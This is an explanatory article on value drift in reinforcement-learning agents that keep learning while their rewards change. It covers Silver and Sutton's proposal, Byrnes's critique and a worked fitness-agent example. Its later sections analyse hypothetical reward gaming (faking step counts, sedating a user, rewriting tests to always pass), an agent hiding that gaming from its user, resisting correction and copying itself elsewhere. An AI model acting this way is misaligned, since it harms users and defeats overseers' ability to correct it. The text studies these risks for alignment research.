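# Value drift in agents that keep learning while their rewards change

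## What can drift when an agent and its reward both keep changing

Value drift occurs when what a learning system in effect pursues changes in a way that the people it serves did not choose and would not endorse if they saw it. LessWrong's *value drift*, a short definition on an online forum, uses the term more broadly, to include people whose beliefs shift with life experience as well as AI systems whose goals change as they learn.

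In AI, the problem is most acute in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Engineers have usually trained such agents first, then deployed them with learning switched off. Some researchers now want agents that keep learning for months or years while people use them. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, describes a health assistant that reads data from a user's wearable devices over many months and adapts its advice to long-term trends. The paper also proposes that the score itself change as the user gives feedback. In such a system the agent, its score, its surroundings and its user can all change together, and it is no longer obvious what it would mean for the agent not to drift.

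### Reward, value and policy

The reward function turns what happens into a number, and training pushes the agent to increase that number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Because rewards often arrive late (a chess player learns the result only at the end of the game), most agents also learn a value function, which estimates future reward. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) defines the value of a situation as the total reward expected from starting there and following a given policy. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less in this total.

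A common way to learn these estimates is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent compares its old estimate V(s) for a situation s with the reward r it has just received plus its estimate for the next situation s′. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. The reward function affects this formula only through r, a reward the agent has already received, so when somebody edits the reward function, the value function at first still mostly reflects the old one. In the simplest case, where no later situation matters and α is 0.1, each visit to a situation closes a tenth of the gap between its current value and its value under the new reward function, so halving the gap takes about seven visits.

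The delay matters because an agent that plans ahead generally uses the value function to compare its options. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, stresses that the reward function corrects the value function's estimates only after a plan has run, and that the two differ in situations unlike those the agent learned from. The reward function alone is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do. The agent's effective objective is the set of trade-offs its choices reveal, whatever the reward function specifies.

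### From episodes to a single stream

Most research on reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes. Each game of Go, for example, is an episode, and the next one starts again from an empty board. Outside games and simulators, resetting like this is often impossible. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management and content recommendation as examples.

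To measure the effect of resets, they also removed every reset from five simulated robot tasks and ran each of four well-known algorithms ten times per task, for three million steps per run. On three of the five tasks, none of the algorithms learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. Overall, results were much better when the researchers restored occasional random resets. In a simulated swimmer, one cause of the trouble was an angle with no upper or lower limit. It gradually fell from 0 to −50 radians in the first million steps, so the agent kept getting readings it had never seen before. The rewards in these tasks stayed fixed and the study measured scores, so it isn't evidence that values drift. The narrower lesson is that resets keep an agent near familiar situations, and an agent with one unbroken stream of experience has to do without them.

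Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, describe such a stream as a history process. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. The environment is a function e that takes the whole history and the next action, and gives a probability for each possible next observation:

e : H × A → Δ(O)

H is the set of possible histories, A the set of actions, and Δ(O) the set of probability distributions over observations. In the traditional formalism, the Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the current state, and researchers usually assume that the agent can return to earlier states. In a history process, the agent cannot return, because every situation after a history h consists of h followed by something more. For example, if a fitness agent recommends an early night twice, the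 user has already heard the advice the second time.

An agent that never stops learning can't be tested in the usual way. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can estimate its average score by repeatedly restarting it from the same point, and that the line between training and testing disappears. They would judge an agent by regret, meaning how much more reward a systematic change to its policy would have earned in the situations it met. They concede that this does not rank two agents, since each meets different situations. Their formula also uses one reward function throughout, so if the reward changes halfway, somebody has to decide which version to use.

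### When the best agent never stops learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. The definition starts from a set of basic behaviours, such as all the possible settings of a particular neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one of these behaviours after each new piece of experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly as a single basic behaviour would. Whether a problem counts as continual therefore depends on the chosen set of behaviours. Abel and colleagues accept this, arguing that practical limits on memory and computation narrow the choice.

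Abel and colleagues used ten grid mazes, each with its own layout and rewards. At every step, the maze had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing without notice. One agent kept its correction size constant at 0.1, and another shrank it gradually to zero. The agent that kept learning earned more on average over 250 runs, a result they call unsurprising.

The setup assumes that whenever the rewards change, the new ones are the right ones to pursue. A fitness agent that promptly followed every change in its reward would count as an excellent continual learner, even if its user disliked where the changes led. The definition explains why an agent might need to keep learning, but it doesn't cover whether a change in the reward was good.

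Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after deployment. First, the agent's own actions change what it learns from: a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters its users' preferences, and so alters its future data. Second, the environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or worn hardware. Third, goals change as the people in charge revise their priorities, and the relative importance of multiple objectives can shift. Fourth, situations arise that no finite period of training contained. A fitness agent could meet all four in one winter: its praise makes the user a keen walker, the evenings grow dark, the user enters a race, and then a virus causes heart-rate readings unlike any the agent had seen.

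Learning of this kind already happens in commercial products. Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers complete a cycle of release and data collection in about two hours or less. With this method, the tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft introduced a similar approach in 2021 to match drivers with riders. Behdin and colleagues don't rate changing goals as the main difficulty in either case, so these successes show that learning in use can work, but not what happens when the goal also changes. Their argument also applies only where a trustworthy reward signal remains available, which is in doubt when users keep adjusting the reward.

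Large language models have mostly followed the older pattern. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers fix a model's weights before testing and release, and as of January 2026 continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models.

### A fitness agent over 26 weeks

No study appears to have followed an agent with an adapting reward for months, so the example here has to be invented. Silver and Sutton suggest that when a user asks for better fitness, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps. These rewards are grounded, meaning that they come from measured consequences rather than from a judge's opinion of the advice beforehand.

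Suppose the agent scores steps, sleep and heart-rate health from 0 to 1, then adds them up using reward weights. The weights start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively, and user feedback moves them evenly to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over 26 weeks. The agent can choose Plan A, which involves a lot of walking and scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.6), or Plan B, which protects sleep and scores (0.6, 0.8, 0.7).

| Weeks elapsed | Weights (steps, sleep, heart) | Reward for plan A | Reward for plan B |
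|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3.25 | 0.4375, 0.375, 0.1875 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| 13 | 0.550, 0.300, 0.150 | 0.735 | 0.675 |
| 26 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Plan A scores 0.3 higher than plan B on steps, 0.3 lower on sleep and 0.1 lower on heart-rate health. Its lead is therefore 0.3 times the steps weight, minus 0.3 times the sleep weight, minus 0.1 times the heart weight. The lead starts at −0.02, rises evenly to 0.14, and passes zero in the fourth week.

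No weight moves by more than about 0.012 in any week. Someone who reviewed the weekly changes would find nothing alarming, yet the advice switches all at once because the agent picks whichever plan scores higher. The weights then keep moving for more than 22 weeks, which accounts for seven eighths of their total change, and the advice stays the same. The switch in advice is therefore a poor measure of how much the reward has changed.

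Nobody can tell from these weights and scores whether the user wanted the change, because they would be the same either way. The user may have been training for a long charity walk and gladly given up some sleep, or may have pressed the approval button on days with an impressive step count without ever meaning to trade sleep for steps.

### Weights, learned values and the user's own standard

So far only the reward weights have changed, but the values the agent has learned can change at different times. Suppose the agent found early on that plan A earns 0.68, has followed plan B ever since, and never tries A again. Its estimate for B stays accurate, but its estimate for A stays at 0.68. The reward for B falls slowly from 0.70 and drops below 0.68 only after 10.4 weeks, so the agent switches plans in the eleventh week, about seven weeks after the reward function began to favour A. During those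 seven weeks, anyone who predicted its behaviour from the current weights would name the wrong plan.

Learned values might also drift while the reward weights stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways this could happen in language-model agents. Tasks encountered during deployment may reward habits that developers would have screened out of training, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. An agent that reflects on conflicting goals may reorganize them under one simpler principle, and agents that share a memory may pass goals on to one another. The essay argues mostly by analogy, though it cites chatbot personas that have persuaded users to spread them.

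The user's own standard for a good result can also change, whether because of an injury, a new job or months of the agent's advice. Agents have trouble even with changes that users announce. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks in which a simulated user revised or withdrew parts of a request. Every model scored lower than on the same tasks without the changes. A common error was putting the new value in the wrong place. A gradual loss of interest in sleep would be even harder to follow, since the user may not mention it or even notice it.

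How to judge the fitness example depends on which of these has moved. If the user still holds to the original weights, switching to plan A loses 0.02 by the user's own standard. The loss is small only because the agent has just two plans to choose from. An agent that could design its own plans might find one scoring (1.0, 0.4, 0.3). That plan rates 0.81 under the final weights, above both of the others, but 0.62 under the original ones. Keeping the old objective is not automatically safe either. If the user's standard has moved along with the weights, an agent that stayed with plan B would end up 0.14 short.

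### What counts as value drift

The definition requires both that the users did not choose the change in the agent's effective objective and that they would not endorse it if they saw it. The change is wanted adaptation if a user chose it by asking for more walking, or if a user who never asked looks at the two plans and is happy with the new one.

Other papers define drift differently. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) uses "value drift" neutrally, for any change in the values that a language model expresses during the later stages of training. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) studies departures from an instructed goal over a long run, with no further training.

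The closest related concept is task drift, which *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes as an agent changing its governing objective without permission from an authenticated source. An agent that updates a security library while fixing a login bug is refining its task. If it goes on to speed up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. Permission is a workable test when someone has stated the task in words. It works less well for the fitness agent, whose user in a sense authorised every small adjustment but may never have considered their combined effect. More generally, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators still lack a criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift, and that existing measures are early and not standardised.

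Falling performance is different from drift. A fitness agent may score worse in January because its user walks less in the cold, even though its objective hasn't changed. In the example, the objective changes while the agent's reward dips slightly, from 0.70 to 0.694, and then climbs to 0.79. A chart of reward over the half year would look like steady improvement whether or not the user wanted plan A.

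Forgetting is a loss of ability. An agent that has forgotten how to plan around sleep cannot produce plan B on request, whereas an agent whose values have drifted can produce it but does not choose it. Some forgetting is desirable. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that bring new kinds of input but leave the old answers correct from changes that alter the right answer to an old question. In the second case, which includes a user truly coming to care less about sleep, the agent should let the old answer go. But forgetting can cause value drift when the agent loses a restraint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continued learning could overwrite a model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

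Changes inside the network are, by themselves, weak evidence of value drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses "representational drift" to mean changes in how a brain or an artificial network represents a task while performance on that task stays the same. Two saved copies of an agent could therefore differ greatly inside and still make the same trade-offs.

### Four views of the problem

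Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to reveal misalignment as it arises and correct it by adjusting the reward the agent maximises. Byrnes thinks such rewards would make a sufficiently capable agent callous and deceptive, and that the agent would plan around any attempt to correct it. Another objection is that users change too, partly because of the agent, so the agent has no fixed standard to drift from. Others would freeze each version of an agent after testing and let it learn again only before the next release, so that people use the system that evaluators tested.

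## The view that user feedback will keep the reward on course

Silver, who developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for early work on reinforcement learning, made their proposal in April 2025. They object to the way developers train chatbots, in which an expert usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it and the model learns to give answers that experts like. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent gets no credit for a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate. Grounded rewards remove that limit. If an unfashionable exercise plan lowers a user's resting heart rate, the agent earns its reward whatever an expert would have thought of it.

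People's opinions can also count as grounded if they come after the outcome. A user who says that a cake tasted good is reporting a consequence of the recipe, while a chef who approves the recipe in advance is only predicting one.

No single measurement would work as the reward for a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward as a single number. The mix of signals depends on the user's goal. For someone who wants to learn Spanish, the network might simply return exam results. Users also occasionally report how satisfied they are, and their answers fine-tune the network. In this two-level scheme, user feedback adjusts the reward function at the upper level, and the agent maximises that reward at the lower level. The scheme is appealing because occasional user ratings can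 steer the large amount of learning the agent does from measurements.

### The case for correcting the reward in use

Silver and Sutton expect some rewards to be wrong at first. Their safety argument is that people can often correct a bad reward step by step, by trial and error. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI maximises paperclip production until it has used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that if the reward function responded to signs of human concern, it could change before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system or neglects long-term well-being.

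GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar case in a commercial product. The company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. It then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and users complained that the target didn't reflect what they needed. GitHub changed the target to include, among other things, how much of the accepted text stays in the finished code, and that measure rose by 20%. User feedback did expose a poor objective, as Silver and Sutton would predict. But GitHub's staff worked out what was wrong and chose the new measures themselves, whereas in the two-level scheme the reward network would have to make the equivalent change from satisfaction ratings.

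Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is distressing people and stop. Learning from physical experience takes time, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials, and they think this may slow AI's self-improvement. The same delay would give users more time to object, but it would also postpone some of the evidence they need, because the harm from months of too little sleep may not show until the agent has learned to recommend short nights.

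They concede that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and so require a high degree of trust. They also concede that systems that move away from human data may be harder to interpret, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, just as it is not when people set goals for each other. The loss of opportunities to intervene matters most, because the argument depends on people noticing mistakes in time. The argument is strongest where mistakes show early and do reversible harm, as with a bad code suggestion. It is weakest where the agent can anticipate the correction and avoid it, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

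### Two updates

The proposal doesn't include an algorithm. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton write that one can treat human feedback as the agent's overall objective, which the agent pursues by building and maximising an "intrinsic" reward. They cite *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. In this literature, the extrinsic reward defines the task, and the intrinsic reward is an extra signal inside the agent that helps it learn.

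*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents a way for an agent to learn its intrinsic reward while it learns how to act. It builds on earlier work by Singh and others, which defined the best intrinsic reward as the one that leads a particular agent to earn the most extrinsic reward. The two rewards can differ because a real agent has limited memory, data and computing time, and may do better at a task when it pursues something slightly different. Previous methods for finding such rewards either tried many candidates or worked only with agents that planned ahead and did not learn.

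Their method carries over to the two-level scheme if user feedback takes the place of the extrinsic reward. Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of the policy and w for the reward weights. J_w(θ) is the total reward that the policy can expect under those weights, and F(θ) is the user's average satisfaction with the policy. First, the policy climbs the current reward:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_w(θ)

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Then the reward weights climb user feedback, with a step size β of their own:

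w′ = w + β ∇_w F(θ′)

The user rates the advice and never sees the weights, so the weights can affect satisfaction only by changing the policy. The chain rule of calculus splits this effect into two factors:

∇_w F(θ′) = ∇_θ′ F(θ′) · ∇_w θ′

The first factor is how much satisfaction would change if the policy changed slightly. The second is how different the policy's latest step would have been under slightly different weights.

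Estimating the first factor properly requires fresh feedback on the new policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reused old experience and corrected for how much more or less likely the new policy was to take each action. A fitness agent could reuse last week's ratings this way only if the user would still give the same ones this week.

The tests used 15 Atari video games, with the game score as the extrinsic reward. Agents that learned an intrinsic reward beat otherwise identical agents on all 15 games, and by more than 10% in human-normalised score on nine. They also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive on 13 of the games, so the gain didn't come just from having an extra reward. These were the best results from a search over several settings. On five simulated robots whose extrinsic reward arrived only every 20 steps, learned rewards improved performance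 on four and worsened it on the fifth.

Another experiment comes closest to what Silver and Sutton propose. The researchers trained the policy on the learned reward alone, while the extrinsic reward continued to adjust the learned one. These agents did about as well as those that received both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on one and better on another. An agent can therefore learn complex behaviour from a reward that a second signal keeps adjusting, which is good evidence that the two-level scheme can work mechanically.

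But the second signal in these experiments was much more reliable than user feedback. A game score is exact and is calculated the same way however the agent plays, whereas a user can get bored or change their standards in response to the agent's behavior. The robot runs lasted a million steps each. In the Atari runs, both step sizes had shrunk to zero by the end, so the policy and the reward had stopped changing.

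### One update on the fitness example

The fitness agent begins with its original weights, under which plan A (more walking) earns 0.68 and plan B (more sleep) earns 0.70. Suppose the agent chooses plan A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so it initially picks each plan half the time. The user's satisfaction averages 0.8 on days with plan A and 0.6 on days with plan B. Let α = 1 and β = 4, so that the changes are large enough to see.

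The gradient for the policy update is p(1 − p) times plan A's reward minus the other plan's, or 0.25 × (−0.02) = −0.005. θ falls to −0.005, and the chance of plan A, which the user prefers, drops from 50% to about 49.9% because the current reward favours the other plan.

The reward update then uses the ratings. Raising θ would increase satisfaction at a rate of 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.05. Each weight affected the policy's step in proportion to the difference between the two plans on that weight's signal.

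| | Steps | Sleep | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Plan A's score minus plan B's | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Effect of the weight on θ′ (× 0.25) | 0.075 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Effect of the weight on satisfaction (× 0.05) | 0.00375 | −0.00375 | −0.00125 |
| New weight (β = 4) | 0.415 | 0.385 | 0.195 |

Plan A now trails by 0.0105 instead of 0.02. (The weights add up to 0.995, but scaling them back to 1 wouldn't change which plan scores higher.) Two more changes of the same size would put plan A ahead by 0.0085. As Silver and Sutton want, the reward is moving towards the plan the user preferred, without anyone rewriting a formula.

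The user never mentioned sleep, however. The sleep weight fell only because the user liked plan A, which happens to involve less sleep. The update would have been the same if the user had enjoyed the scenery on the walks, which none of the three signals measures. More varied plans would help separate these explanations, since some would combine long walks with plenty of sleep.

The size of the correction also depends on how often the agent tries both plans. The term p(1 − p) appears in both factors, and it shrinks as the agent chooses one plan more consistently. If the agent chose plan A only 1% of the time, the same ratings would move the weights about 640 times less than if it chose each plan half the time. Feedback therefore corrects the reward most easily while the agent still chooses both plans often, and hardly at all once it almost always chooses the same one. Making the agent keep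 trying both plans would prevent this, but the user would sometimes get advice that the agent currently rates as worse.

### Why the two speeds matter

A user rates the agent's current behaviour, which depends partly on earlier rewards. If the reward weights change again before the policy has adapted to the last change, the ratings mostly concern the old weights, but the update applies them to the new ones. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) deals with this by updating the policy N times for every update to the reward.

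How large N should be depends on how quickly the agent learns. With the simple learning rule described earlier, the agent takes 22 visits to close 90% of the gap between old and new values. If the fitness agent meets each situation once a day, that means waiting about three weeks before judging a change in the reward, which allows only eight changes in half a year. If the weights changed every week, as in the 26-week example, the agent would revise its reward before the user had properly experienced the previous revision.

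The ride-hailing company Lyft saw a similar delay when it switched on its matching system. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that most measures of the market took two to three hours to settle. The system can send a driver across town only when a passenger wants to go there, so the distribution of cars takes time to improve. To measure the effect after the market settled, Lyft needed test periods of more than four hours, which was unusually long for the company.

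A slow upper level allows more evidence to accumulate about whether the reward is right, but it also gives the policy longer to exploit each mistake in the reward before the next correction. The 2019 algorithm largely avoids this dilemma because it can start again. It evaluates a reward by how well an agent does over a whole simulated lifetime of learning, then begins another lifetime with a new task and a random policy. A fitness agent has one user and one continuous history, so its reward would have to be right after far fewer attempts.

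### Cursor Tab and Lyft

Behdin and colleagues argue that learning after deployment already works, citing Cursor Tab and Lyft. Cursor's own account, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), confirms the figures given earlier: a cycle of two hours or less, 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both percentages are relative changes for the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

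The reward produced this restraint. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code. Cursor releases new versions so often because its training method needs data from the current policy, and each update makes the previous data out of date.

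Behdin and colleagues list changing goals among the challenges in Cursor Tab. But Jain describes no process by which user feedback changes the reward function. When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the rejection goes into a formula that Cursor's engineers wrote, and the model learns from the result. The 25% threshold would stay the same even if every user wanted fewer interruptions, unless an engineer changed it.

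Lyft's system learns even faster. It keeps a running estimate of how much an available driver can expect to earn over the next few hours, given the place and time. For instance, if one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. The system updates these estimates with temporal-difference learning as trips come in, and uses them every few seconds to match drivers with passengers. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above those of the previous week and came back down within days.

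Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off for a month everywhere it operated. It couldn't give the new system to only half its users, because moving drivers around the city would have affected the other half too. With the system on, the number of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using the company's internal models, Azagirre and colleagues put the added revenue at more than $30 million a year.

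The reward function in Lyft's system is a driver's earnings from a trip, or zero while the driver waits. The scores for possible matches change constantly, but they come from the value function, and the paper describes no adaptation of the reward itself. Lyft collected star ratings as a measure of user satisfaction and used them to evaluate the experiment. In a two-level scheme, those ratings would have adjusted the weight the system gave to earnings compared with, say, waiting times.

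Both cases are strong evidence for the lower level of Silver and Sutton's scheme, but engineers still controlled the upper level. Feedback also arrived quickly in both cases. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion at once, and a trip ends within the hour, but a fitness agent may wait months to learn whether its advice was good.

### Whether a fixed policy is safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that stopping an agent's learning once its developers have tested it is not a safe alternative to continual learning, because the world keeps changing while the agent's policy stays fixed. Such a policy will either "degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and they think both carry risks. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about hardware failures and pandemics, which a system with fixed behaviour may not detect. A fitness agent frozen before its user developed a heart condition could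 keep recommending the same long walks.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated pendulum that rusts. The agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while friction at the joint gradually increases. One agent learned continuously for 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran it with learning switched off. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning, but on the rusting one they fell behind because they had never learned to push hard enough against the extra friction. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

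This case clearly shows a fixed policy losing competence, but it provides little evidence about value drift. The reward function was correct and never changed, so the agent that kept learning had no opportunity to acquire a worse objective. Behdin and colleagues warn that a worn sensor can send misleading readings and corrupt whatever an agent learns from them. A failing heart-rate monitor could do more damage to the fitness agent if it keeps learning than if its policy is fixed.

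The comparison also leaves out the middle course of periodic retraining, since none of the saved pendulum policies was ever updated. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way for an agent to keep learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, which limits the agent to what those people know. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether one worries more about an agent that responds too slowly to the world or one that changes in ways nobody has checked.

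They advise developers to monitor a learning agent continuously for changes in performance and breaches of safety limits, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case the agent behaves unexpectedly. But if that fallback is a saved copy, it will become outdated, as the pendulum policies did, so someone will have to keep updating and testing it.

### Silver's plans since the proposal

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. He aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the 2018 method for learning intrinsic rewards, will run its reinforcement learning. His appointment is at most a hint that the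 company will use learned rewards, because it confirmed the appointment but declined to comment further.

Silver's more recent remarks on safety emphasize simulation instead. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he describes placing agents in simulations where they learn to achieve goals and work together. Developers could then see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. He gives few details about the simulations.

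Simulation could fill a gap in the 2025 proposal. Developers could try different speeds for the two updates, let an agent keep learning from bad rewards, and start again as often as they liked, without harming a user. But they could not easily simulate how a particular person reacts to months of advice, which the upper level of the scheme depends on. A simulated person reacts only in the ways its designers thought to include or its training data contained.

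## The view that every reward in the adjustable family is unsafe

Steven Byrnes responded to Silver and Sutton in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes has worked for years on what source code would give a reinforcement learning agent a particular motive, and he agrees with them that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn by experience. But he argues that the rewards they propose would produce something like a human sociopath, an agent that cooperates only while cooperating benefits it. He doesn't have a good plan for solving this problem and doesn't think anyone else does.

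Byrnes begins by distinguishing understanding what people want from caring about it. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what the man wants, but this alone doesn't make them want to help him. Most people do care about others, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward function. Chatbots behave decently because they learned to imitate text that such people wrote. An agent whose behaviour came almost entirely from pursuing rewards based on heart rates and exam results would have neither source of kindness, so Byrnes expects it to be indifferent to people unless its reward function makes up for this.

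### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward as written by doing something its designers did not want. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of following the course. Byrnes imagines a fitness agent whose reward counts the steps registered on a wearable tracker. The agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward also counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user.

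Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent's learned values match the reward in familiar situations but differ from it in new ones. Byrnes's clearest example is a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would rate the drug very highly, but only after the person had taken it. The person decides beforehand, using a learned value function that rates addiction as bad. Some people even alter their own reward function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Such choices are sensible for a person, but an agent's programmers would be alarmed if it avoided experiences meant to shape its values.

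An agent that keeps learning corrects most misgeneralisation by itself. If it overestimates the reward from a plan, it tries the plan, receives a poor reward and lowers its estimate. Replying to a reader, Byrnes named two exceptions. The agent may deliberately avoid the situation that would correct its estimate, or the mistaken plan may be irreversible, such as editing the reward function or copying itself to other computers.

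Continued learning doesn't fix specification gaming, because a plan that games the reward function does earn a high reward. The longer the agent learns, the more closely its values fit the reward function, including the parts its designers got wrong.

### A hundred reward weights

Byrnes finds the two-level scheme vague and guesses at how it would work. In his version, users press a "good" or a "bad" button, and a small learning system inside the reward function uses their answers to set the weights on, say, 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He calls this family of rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every setting of the weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, a better way of choosing among the settings does not help.

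The fitness agent from earlier shows how this could happen with three weights. Plan A involves long walks and plan B protects sleep. Suppose the agent is now capable enough to consider two more plans: following plan B while the tracker sits on a paint shaker, and sedating the user.

| Plan | Scores (steps, sleep, heart) | Original weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Weights after 26 weeks (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | No weight on steps (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
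|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long walks | 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| B: protected sleep | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| B with the tracker on a shaker | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Sedation | 0.3, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The shaker plan scores the same as plan B on sleep and heart-rate health and 0.4 higher on steps. Its lead is therefore 0.4 times the steps weight, which keeps it ahead of plan B at any positive steps weight. If the user discovers the shaker and complains until the steps weight reaches zero, the shaker loses its advantage, but sedation becomes the best plan, so changing the weights only changes which measurement the agent gains most by faking.

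Silver and Sutton propose a neural network, which could do more than reweight three numbers. For example, it might learn to discount steps recorded while the user's phone hasn't moved. Byrnes replies that a learned rule inside the reward function changes the form of specification gaming without removing it, since the agent can then try to fake the phone's movement too. The rule would still stop an agent too clumsy to do this, so his argument depends heavily on how capable the agent is.

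### Why a capable agent might resist correction

Developers already deal with bad rewards through what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train an agent, see what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this will keep working for some time. It fails once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the developers' intervention and plan around it like any other obstacle.

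The fitness agent can have an incentive to hide the shaker from the user. Under the original weights, plan B earns 0.70 a week and the shaker earns 0.86. If the user notices the shaker after two weeks and makes the agent follow plan B for the other 24, the agent collects 2 × 0.86 + 24 × 0.70 = 18.52 by those weights. If it could hide the shaker for all 26 weeks, it would collect 22.36. An agent that cannot foresee the correction games the reward openly and the user catches it, but one that foresees the correction and can deceive the user does better by hiding the shaker.

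These totals use the original weights even for the weeks after the correction. An agent that judged those weeks by the reward function in force at the time might not object to being corrected. In a follow-up from August 2025, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains why he expects agents to judge the future by their present desires. He imagines a man halfway through a years-long project to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses, because without his motivation the project would fail. Byrnes expects the same of any agent that cares about the distant future, though only as a strong default, since people often welcome changes in what they want and think of themselves as older and wiser.

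Early warnings may not help much. If a weaker agent tries to hide something and fails, Byrnes expects its developers to train away the visible failure and conclude that they have solved the problem.

### What applies to present agents

Specification gaming needs no foresight. An agent rewarded for passing software tests can replace them with code that always reports a pass. A fitness agent could discover by chance that a certain exercise makes the user's tracker overcount, and start recommending that exercise.

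Byrnes thinks developers can handle such cases. When a reader pointed to dishonesty in OpenAI's o3 model, Byrnes called it a minor problem that companies would fix without new ideas. Coercing users, deceiving developers and escaping to other computers require far more capable agents. His prediction of callousness concerns agents that get nearly all their tendencies from reinforcement learning, so it applies less directly to an agent built on a language model, which begins with habits learned from human writing.

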